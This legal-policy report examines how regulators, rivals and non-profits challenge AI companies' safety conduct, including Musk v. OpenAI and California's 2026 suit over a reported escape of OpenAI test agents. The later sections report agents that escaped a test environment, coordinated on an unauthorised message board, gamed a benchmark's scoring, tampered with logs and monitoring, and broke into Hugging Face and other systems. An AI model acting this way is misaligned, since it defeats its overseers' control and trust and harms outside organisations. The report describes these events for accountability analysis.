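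The charge applies more to the campaigners than to the authorities. Campaigners have no comparable right to complain about safety frameworks or evaluations, so they reasonably bring the complaints that the law allows. (Competitors can also sue over GDPR breaches in some countries.) But a regulator that set its AI priorities by the complaints it received would focus on training data and give almost no attention to bioweapons.

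Legislators may soon narrow this route. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the EU's member states, approved a text that would change the GDPR's rules for AI. According to noyb's *AI*, a statement opposing the change, Article 88bis of the text would generally give companies a legitimate interest in using personal data to develop or run AI. People would keep their right to object. Supporters of looser rules want to help European companies compete. PPC Land cites a claim by Mario Draghi, former president of the European Central Bank, that the GDPR has raised these companies' data costs by about 20% compared with US firms.

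The change is not yet law, because the European Parliament must also agree. If it passes in the form noyb describes, complaints like those over Meta's and X's training would be much harder to win. Complaints like Holmen's should be less affected, because a legal basis for using someone's data does not remove the duty to keep that data accurate.

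## Competitors' cases under competition, advertising and charity law

The GDPR protects people, so a company cannot complain to a data protection authority that a rival misused the company's data. But it can lose customers to a rival that gains an advantage by breaking the GDPR. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice opened ways to challenge that advantage, through competition authorities in 2023 and through competitors' own lawsuits in 2024.

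### Two European rulings

In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Facebook not to combine its users' data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites unless the users freely agreed. It held that the practice abused Facebook's dominance in social networking, and relied largely on the GDPR to explain why. Meta, Facebook's owner, objected that only data protection authorities may decide whether a company has broken the GDPR.

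The Court of Justice rejected that objection in July 2023, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (case C-252/21). A competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs the finding to establish an abuse of dominance. A breach can be an important sign that the company is not competing fairly, but it does not prove an abuse by itself. The competition authority must cooperate with the data protection authorities and cannot contradict a decision they have already made about the same conduct. It can continue alone if it asks for their view and they don't reply within a reasonable time.

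A rival can therefore put a data protection argument into a competition complaint. This works only against a dominant company, and it can be slow. The Bundeskartellamt closed the Facebook case in October 2024, more than five years after its order, once Meta had given users more control over how it combined their data. An authority might treat a breach of the AI Act as a similar sign of abuse, but the ruling concerned only the GDPR.

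In *Lindenapotheke* (case C-21/23), a pharmacist sued a German competitor to stop him from selling medicines through Amazon unless he obtained customers' explicit consent to the use of their order data. In October 2024 the Court of Justice held that such orders reveal information about health, even for medicines that need no prescription. It also held that the GDPR does not prevent a country from letting competitors sue over GDPR breaches under its unfair-competition law.

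Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling on 27 March 2025 and found for the competitor, seven years after the first judgment in the case. German law lets a company sue a rival for breaking a statutory rule if that rule regulates market conduct. The court decided that the GDPR's restriction on using health data is such a rule. It did not decide that every GDPR duty qualifies, and other countries need not allow such suits.

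An AI company that had paid for licensed training data could try to use this route against a rival that took personal data unlawfully. German unfair-competition law also bans misleading advertising and lets competitors sue over it directly, so the company could challenge a false safety claim without relying on the GDPR.

### False advertising in the United States

The main American equivalent is the Lanham Act, a federal law that bans false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must have lost sales or reputation, and that the loss must flow from the deception. Customers cannot sue under this rule, and a campaign group with nothing to sell would normally fail too. A rival thus has a right to sue that California's SB 53 gives to no private party, but it must prove that:

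- the advertisement made a false or misleading statement of fact about a product;
- the statement deceived a substantial part of the audience, or tended to;
- the deception was likely to influence what people bought;
- the plaintiff suffered, or is likely to suffer, a commercial injury as a result.

Courts usually presume that a literally false statement deceived people. When a statement is true but misleading, the plaintiff normally needs evidence of how customers understood it, such as a survey.

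Suppose an AI company advertises that its model blocks 99% of prompt-injection attacks, and a rival's tests find that it blocks 70%. The figures are invented, but Anthropic's published comparison of its own and rivals' resistance to prompt injection is roughly this kind of claim. Outsiders can test such claims, and business customers care about them because an attack could expose their data. If the advertisement said that tests had proved the figure, the rival could prove that claim false by showing that the tests did not support the figure.

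The claim "We take safety seriously" would be much harder to attack, because courts treat such statements as *puffery*, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable customer to rely on as fact. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. Most general claims about responsible AI are no easier to measure than that slogan.

Precise claims in safety documents are hard to challenge for other reasons. A rival can usually sue over a promise about future conduct, such as xAI's pledge not to release models that lied more than half the time, only if the company never meant to keep it. A company could also argue that a system card is technical reporting, since another appeals court refused in 2013 to treat contested conclusions in a scientific article as false advertising. And a false statement about bioweapons may not reduce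 rivals' sales, since few customers choose a chatbot because it can't help with weapons.

A cheaper option is the National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body. Competitors can bring challenges there for a fee, and the advertiser must show that it has a reasonable basis for its claims, whereas in court the challenger must prove them false. The NAD cannot fine advertisers, but it can refer a case to the FTC if the advertiser refuses to take part or to follow a recommendation. In 2025 the NAD asked Apple to change its claim that certain AI features were "available now" and Microsoft to change claims about productivity gains from Copilot. It raised both cases on its own initiative, and neither concerned safety.

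No AI company appears to have used any of these European or American routes against a rival's statements about a model's dangers, tests or safeguards. Even the broad suit that began with Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) came from non-profits. One reason may be that a company that sues a rival risks a counterclaim, which could force it to hand over its own test records.

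The closest case is a small part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Musk and xAI argued under the Lanham Act that OpenAI's false statements had injured them as direct competitors. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's marketing falsely presented it as a non-profit developing safe, open-source AI for the public good. Testing a model could not settle this claim because it concerns the organisation's purpose.

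Musk lost both of his advertising claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, dismissed his Lanham Act claim because "Musk is not xAI himself". His claim under California advertising law failed because he had helped to write the public statements he said had misled him. xAI's part of the Lanham Act claim survived, although the 2026 trial did not cover it. Tushnet (2025), in *court holds Elon Musk couldn't be deceived by statements he coauthored*, however, treats the whole Lanham Act claim as having failed.

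### Lawsuits over customers and staff

When AI companies sue each other, they fight over access to customers, staff and technology. In August 2025 xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas. They alleged that Apple's agreement to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out other chatbots, and that the App Store ranked Grok unfairly. The judge let the case proceed that autumn.

xAI also accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through engineers it had hired away. A federal judge dismissed that suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI has appealed, arguing that the judge wrongly discounted evidence from former employees (MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026)).

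Complaints about WhatsApp led to official action more quickly. In October 2025 Meta announced that other companies' general-purpose chatbots would have to leave WhatsApp by mid-January, but its own Meta AI could stay. Smaller chatbot companies complained to competition authorities in Europe and Brazil. In December the European Commission opened an investigation. That month Italy's competition authority, which had been examining Meta AI since July, ordered Meta to suspend the ban while the Italian investigation continued. Meta then let rival chatbots keep serving users with Italian phone numbers.

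These cases fit the prediction that rivals speak up when winning would bring them business. The chatbot companies knew exactly what they would lose from the ban, and the authorities could read Meta's terms. When a company skips a safety test, its rivals can't tell what they have lost as a result, and the authorities can't confirm the omission by reading the company's terms.

### Musk v. OpenAI: from donor to plaintiff

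Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He gave it $38 million according to the figure used at trial, or $44.6 million according to his complaint. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the non-profit, that later raised billions from Microsoft. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the non-profit's control of the business.

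Musk's case reached trial because of his donations rather than his position as a competitor. He needed to show that they had created a *charitable trust*, a legal duty to use them only for an agreed charitable purpose. Otherwise, Fortune (2025) explained, he would have had no standing to challenge the restructuring. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the plan because it was "a toss-up" whether a trust existed (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). But she offered an early trial because she thought the public interest was strong.

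In January 2026 she sent the case to a jury. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes her summary of the two terms Musk said he had attached to his gifts, which were that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit. Musk could argue that OpenAI had betrayed its safety mission, but the trust claim depended mainly on those two promises, neither of which concerned safety.

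By the start of the trial, Musk had narrowed his case to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted the court to restore OpenAI's non-profit status and remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. He also wanted $150 billion for the charity.

### What came out at trial

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. She repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety or arguing about it at length. Witnesses could still describe how OpenAI had handled safety internally, because that was relevant to whether the non-profit was pursuing its mission.

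Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific evidence. She testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

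Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, said the company had disbanded two teams concerned with long-term risks. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she also said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it. Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous, but wanted the company to set a precedent for stronger ones. Natasha McCauley, a former director, said the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it.

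Two expert witnesses added less. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said that a non-profit board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and lied about it. He assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts, and he had earned at least $300,000 for his work, according to Piedmont Exedra. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, described the dangers of a race to build advanced AI. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* points out that his testimony could not show a breach of any particular founding commitment.

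This testimony gave the public sworn evidence about decisions inside a frontier AI company, which comparisons of published documents cannot provide. But the episodes involving GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo took place before OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, so they could not show that OpenAI had broken one. They also revealed nothing about the models OpenAI was selling in 2026.

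### A verdict on timing

On 18 May, the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He filed his claims in August 2024, and the time limit was three years. He said he had realised only in late 2022 that OpenAI had betrayed the charity. OpenAI replied that it had spent his donations and set up the for-profit company years earlier. Jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

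The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and immediately dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft. She said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) quotes Musk's complaint that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and reports that he planned to appeal.

Delay may be a general weakness of monitoring by rivals. Musk had little commercial reason to fight OpenAI before he owned a competing company, and by then the events he complained about were years old. A campaign group or an official who oversees charities could have acted in 2019.

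In July 2026 Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims over the alliance between OpenAI and Microsoft. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, write that he appears to be the only private litigant making a broad antitrust attack on such alliances. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, observes that the trial may have hurt his antitrust case, because witnesses spent three weeks describing how fiercely AI companies compete.

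### The petition to California's attorney general

Non-profit groups challenged the same restructuring without going to court. On 9 April 2025, more than 50 organisations, including foundations, unions and civic groups, sent California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They did not need standing, because California law requires the attorney general to supervise charitable assets and anyone can ask him to act.

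In the petition, the groups argued that a charity's assets must serve its stated purpose, which for OpenAI was to develop AI that was safe and benefited the public. Under the new plan, they said, a corporate board with no duty to the public would decide how to balance safety against profit. They asked Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets and transfer them to independent non-profits. California had done something similar in the 1990s, when non-profit health providers became for-profit companies. San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* put the sum at stake at up to $300 billion.

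OpenAI abandoned the plan to end the non-profit's control on 5 May, saying it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, where it is incorporated. This statement is unusually direct evidence that outside pressure mattered, though OpenAI had a motive to credit civic leaders instead of Musk. Four days earlier, Gonzalez Rogers had allowed much of Musk's case to continue. Musk's lawyers called the new plan a "cosmetic restructuring", according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*.

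The official inquiries began before the petition. Both attorneys general were already examining the restructuring in December 2024, and the petition cites a brief that Delaware filed that month. Meta, a rival, also wrote to Bonta that month, urging him to block the change.

On 28 October 2025 the two attorneys general announced that they would not oppose a revised restructuring. In return, OpenAI accepted conditions that included the following:

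- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the for-profit company's board but can observe its meetings.
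- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance.

The committee's power to halt a release goes further than SB 53, which lets no one block an unsafe model. But the committee belongs to OpenAI, which weakens it as a check on the company. Almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the agreement, and outsiders cannot see the committee's deliberations. The coalition did not get the independent non-profits it wanted. Instead, the Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company. Musk's lawyer told the jury in 2026 that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*).

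| | Musk's lawsuit | The coalition's petition |
|---|---|---|
| Right to act | Depended on proving that his donations created a trust | Anyone may petition |
| Main demands | $150 billion for the charity, non-profit status restored, Altman and Brockman removed | Halt the restructuring, value the assets, move them to independent non-profits |
| Time to a result | 21 months | Under 7 months |
| Result | Dismissed as too late | Non-profit kept control, with conditions on safety, but no transfer of assets |
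| New evidence about safety | Sworn testimony from insiders | Little, since it relied mainly on published material |

The attorneys general had leverage that Musk and the coalition lacked. OpenAI wanted to finish the restructuring before the end of 2025 because part of a large investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on it, and a lawsuit by the attorneys general could have delayed it for years. Regulators had similar leverage over Volkswagen. The coalition contributed a legal argument and public support. Musk's lawsuit probably helped too, because it meant a judge might still block the deal. These pressures would all have worked less well on a company that needed nothing from the state. OpenAI later subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised the restructuring.

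### Did the rival's motive discredit the evidence?

OpenAI made Musk's motive central to its defence. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of "pretending to represent the public", and its lawyer William Savitt told the jury that Musk had brought the case to "harm a competitor" (Time (2026)). There was support for this view, as Musk had led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets in February 2025. On the stand, he argued that companies seeking profit could not be trusted with AI, then acknowledged that xAI was such a company. When asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, he replied, "Why would it be a card?", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

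The judge called the trial "a gigantic irony" for similar reasons, though not in front of the jury. But Musk lost because he sued too late, not because of his motive. The jury therefore never considered OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, which would have denied him a remedy because he had recruited OpenAI's staff for a rival business.

Musk's motive also has little bearing on whether the safety testimony was true. Murati, Campbell and McCauley testified under oath from first-hand knowledge, so their evidence did not depend on Musk's honesty. Murati now runs a competing AI company, so her evidence deserves some of the same caution, but false testimony would have exposed her to prosecution. Musk's interest affected which facts his lawyers looked for, and OpenAI's lawyers had the opposite interest. When they questioned her, Campbell said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to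 safety was better than xAI's.

Musk's motive probably did more damage outside the courtroom. He had named Bonta as an involuntary defendant, and in late January 2025 Bonta asked the judge to remove him from the case, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction over him (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)). That spring, Bonta's office also declined to join Musk's side. It said it did not see how the suit served the public interest, and pointed to Musk's attempt to acquire OpenAI's assets for himself.

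## The Hugging Face attack and the lawsuits of 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had declined to join Musk's case against OpenAI, sued the company himself on 16 November 2026. His suit concerns AI agents that escaped from an OpenAI test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Four days earlier, four non-profit groups had sued OpenAI and its main American competitors, citing the same attack. Both suits use California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), under which a campaign group must meet much stricter requirements than the attorney general.

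### Who noticed the attack

OpenAI did not notice the break-in while it was happening, although its staff had seen warning signs for weeks. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
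| 5 July | After a second alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems |
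| 20 July | OpenAI linked that activity to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. In early July, the leaders who handled incidents had not realised that the agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered.

The California Attorney General's Office states in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's report, however, the company found the activity itself and then informed Hugging Face. Both accounts may be true, because OpenAI made the connection only after contacting Hugging Face about exposed login credentials, four days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

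The agents left traces on Hugging Face's servers, which gave the company evidence that no campaign group could have gathered. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face advised other defenders to keep a capable AI model ready on their own servers, partly because the safety filters on hosted models can lock out someone who is investigating an attack.

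But Hugging Face could not see what had gone wrong inside OpenAI. Its chief executive called for the details to be released so others could study them, and for $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that other AI executives also pressed OpenAI for an explanation, and that on 23 July Greg Brockman dodged journalists' questions about the attack. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report, following a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee.

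### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders examine its records. Soon after the attack, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, had called for companies to investigate the causes of serious misbehaviour by AI agents. It wanted independent researchers to run or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

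Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. The investigators' opening statement appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any task in the cybersecurity test. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

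These findings changed the explanation of the attack. The agents could already produce the answers that Hugging Face thought they were looking for, and seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face could not have worked this out from its own servers.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong picked out further details from *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*. METR estimated that 30–40% of the programs in the test were impossible to break into by the intended method. This could matter in court, because cheating is easier to foresee when so many tasks are impossible. METR also found that agents rarely seemed to try to avoid detection by humans.

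OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, which left out the preceding weeks, when the agents took over its internal service. The investigators could not query the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. One reader noted that none of the investigators' seven agreed questions covered whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

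The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. They used AI to read the agents' records, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. OpenAI covered the cost, about $400,000 at list price. In one case, the AI analysis failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators caught that mistake, but they may have missed others.

Another reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also published most of the limitations its critics cite, and its findings were embarrassing for OpenAI. The report is therefore good evidence of what happened during that week in July, but weak evidence of how often such things happen at OpenAI.

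### From the attack to the authorities

Several states acted before METR had published anything. On 3 August Iowa led 15 states in demanding information from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). The states wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws "based on facts already in the public record" (quoted in City & State Pennsylvania (2026)). On 24 August Alabama, a member of the coalition, announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

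METR's report came out later that week, so it cannot have triggered either step. The public facts the states relied on came mainly from Hugging Face, which had announced the intrusion, and OpenAI, which had admitted responsibility.

California announced its formal investigation in early September but may have started work earlier. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued less than seven weeks later.

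### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could escape, and of monitoring them too little. He also accuses it of misleading the public. OpenAI had said that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight, but Bonta alleges that it broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

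The UCL suits these accusations because it is so broad. It bans three kinds of business practice:

- *Unlawful* practices, which break some other law.
- *Unfair* practices, which can be wrong even if no other law forbids them.
- *Fraudulent* practices, which are likely to deceive the public.

A public prosecutor does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed the statement and lost money.

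Bonta's other claim is *public nuisance*, an old legal doctrine about interference with rights that a whole community shares. The doctrine can apply broadly. In California's lead-paint litigation, an appeals court in 2017 largely upheld a ruling that made former paint manufacturers pay for removing lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta will probably have to show that OpenAI's testing is a continuing danger, since the attack ended in July.

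His evidence comes mostly from OpenAI itself:

| Allegation | Where the information came from |
|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's and OpenAI's announcements |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | METR's figures, based on access that OpenAI granted |
| OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of escape | OpenAI's technical report describes the alerts |
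| Agents used inside OpenAI could disable monitoring | OpenAI's report of early October |
| Agents attacked other organisations | OpenAI and third parties |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI's statements to the attorney general's office |
| OpenAI lacked the monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for | The framework is public, so anyone can compare it with events |

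The allegation about the Preparedness Framework appears in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. The allegation resembles the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, but Bonta does not mention any campaign group's complaint in his opening argument.

The most important new fact is the figure of 80 incidents, which took an official investigation to obtain. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the 80 may have been minor escapes that harmed nobody, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI hid serious attacks. But Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, so even his office cannot tell how serious they were.

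He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Unlike METR, he can ask a judge to order the company to hand over more.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes him as saying that since the attack OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

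Pusateri has a point about the industry. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. But a shared weakness is not much of a legal defence, and Bonta's case also concerns what OpenAI told the public. OpenAI's own research gives some support to Bonta's argument that the danger continues. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cites a November research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

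### Why Bonta used the older laws

Bonta sued under the UCL and nuisance law, not directly under SB 53. The older laws probably fit the case better. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe. OpenAI could also argue that SB 53 binds it only to its second, vaguer framework. Under the UCL, it doesn't matter which document is official if OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to deceive people.

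SB 53 could still play a part, because a breach of it could count as an "unlawful" practice under the UCL.

The UCL allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company, would together owe up to $400,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted each communication that was likely to deceive as a violation.

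The court orders Bonta wants could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. He has asked the court to stop the practices he calls unlawful, make OpenAI remove the danger to the public, and take away any profits from the violations. OpenAI has already made some changes voluntarily. According to the complaint, as reported by Headwaters Wire, on 25 September OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, the day after Bonta served his subpoena. An injunction would let a judge punish OpenAI if it went back to its old practices.

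### Other states' suits over ChatGPT

Other states had already sued OpenAI, but those suits concerned what ChatGPT tells its users. Florida sued on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack, and named Altman personally as a defendant. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including fraud, negligence and public nuisance, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

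Florida's case also starts from what the company has published. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes they are true but has yet to prove them. The office also alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI CEO*). If OpenAI received such warnings from outsiders, they could help prove that it knew of the danger, even if they changed nothing at the time.

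Boone reports that by mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. The states allege that the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Researchers who posed as teenagers had reported similar behaviour in 2025. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

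These cases have identifiable victims whose families can describe the harm to a jury. Bonta's case depends much more on the risk of future harm.

### The non-profits' lawsuit

On 12 November, four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco, seeking to restrain the whole frontier industry. The groups were Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group; the Heat Initiative, which had tested Character.AI; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), says the aim is to stop the companies' development of advanced systems "that proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". This is *strategic litigation*, a lawsuit meant to change a practice or set a precedent beyond the claimant's own interest.

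The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups argue that the companies are building systems they do not fully understand and cannot reliably control, and that these systems are already breaking the law. The opening pages of their complaint list four incidents besides the Hugging Face attack, all from press reports. Two involved OpenAI's agents, which tried to hack a university's digital library and got into an Australian government health database. The other two involved Anthropic's models, which sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

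The groups quote the companies on the larger danger. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the suit, Anthropic warned investors in a stock-market filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The companies cannot easily disown their own warnings about AI, but a general warning is weak evidence that a particular business practice is illegal. Using the warnings in court could also make companies less candid.

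### Who may sue under the UCL

Until 2004 anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the public, even if they had lost nothing. Some lawyers abused this by suing small businesses over trivial violations to extract settlements. In November 2004 California voters passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people and organisations that have lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

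That seemed to exclude most campaign groups until July 2023, when the California Supreme Court decided *California Medical Association v. Aetna*. The association, which represents doctors, objected to the health insurer Aetna's threats against doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising its members. The court held that staff time can count as lost money or property if an organisation diverts it to counter an unfair practice that threatens its existing mission. Time spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it does not count.

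Applied to loss of control over AI, the rules would probably work like this:

| Possible claimant | Loss | Can it sue under the UCL? |
|---|---|---|
| A resident who fears a future attack | None | No |
| A subscriber who paid for an AI product because of a false safety claim | The price paid | Probably |
| Hugging Face | Cost of investigating and repairing the damage | Probably |
| A group that diverted 200 staff hours to helping hospitals defend themselves | Staff time | Probably, if this served its existing mission |
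| A group that spent money only on its lawsuit | Legal costs | No |
| The attorney general | None needed | Yes |

Hugging Face would have one of the simplest claims, but it could sue for its own losses without addressing the wider danger. The four non-profits want to address that danger, so each company's lawyers will probably ask what each group spent and why.

The groups have good reason to sue in a California court, because the US Supreme Court rejected a similar theory of standing for federal cases in 2024. It held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose what the defendant does.

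### What the groups would still have to prove

Standing would only allow the groups to sue. They must also tie their own spending to something each of the five companies did. A group that diverted staff because of the Hugging Face attack has a loss caused by OpenAI, but not obviously one caused by Meta, which appears in none of the five incidents described at the start of the complaint.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, but the groups have asked for an injunction. California courts have often allowed private UCL claims based on laws that private parties could not enforce directly. A court might therefore let a group rely on a breach of SB 53, unless it found that legislators had meant to prevent this. Such a ruling would give campaigners much of the private enforcement that SB 53 left out.

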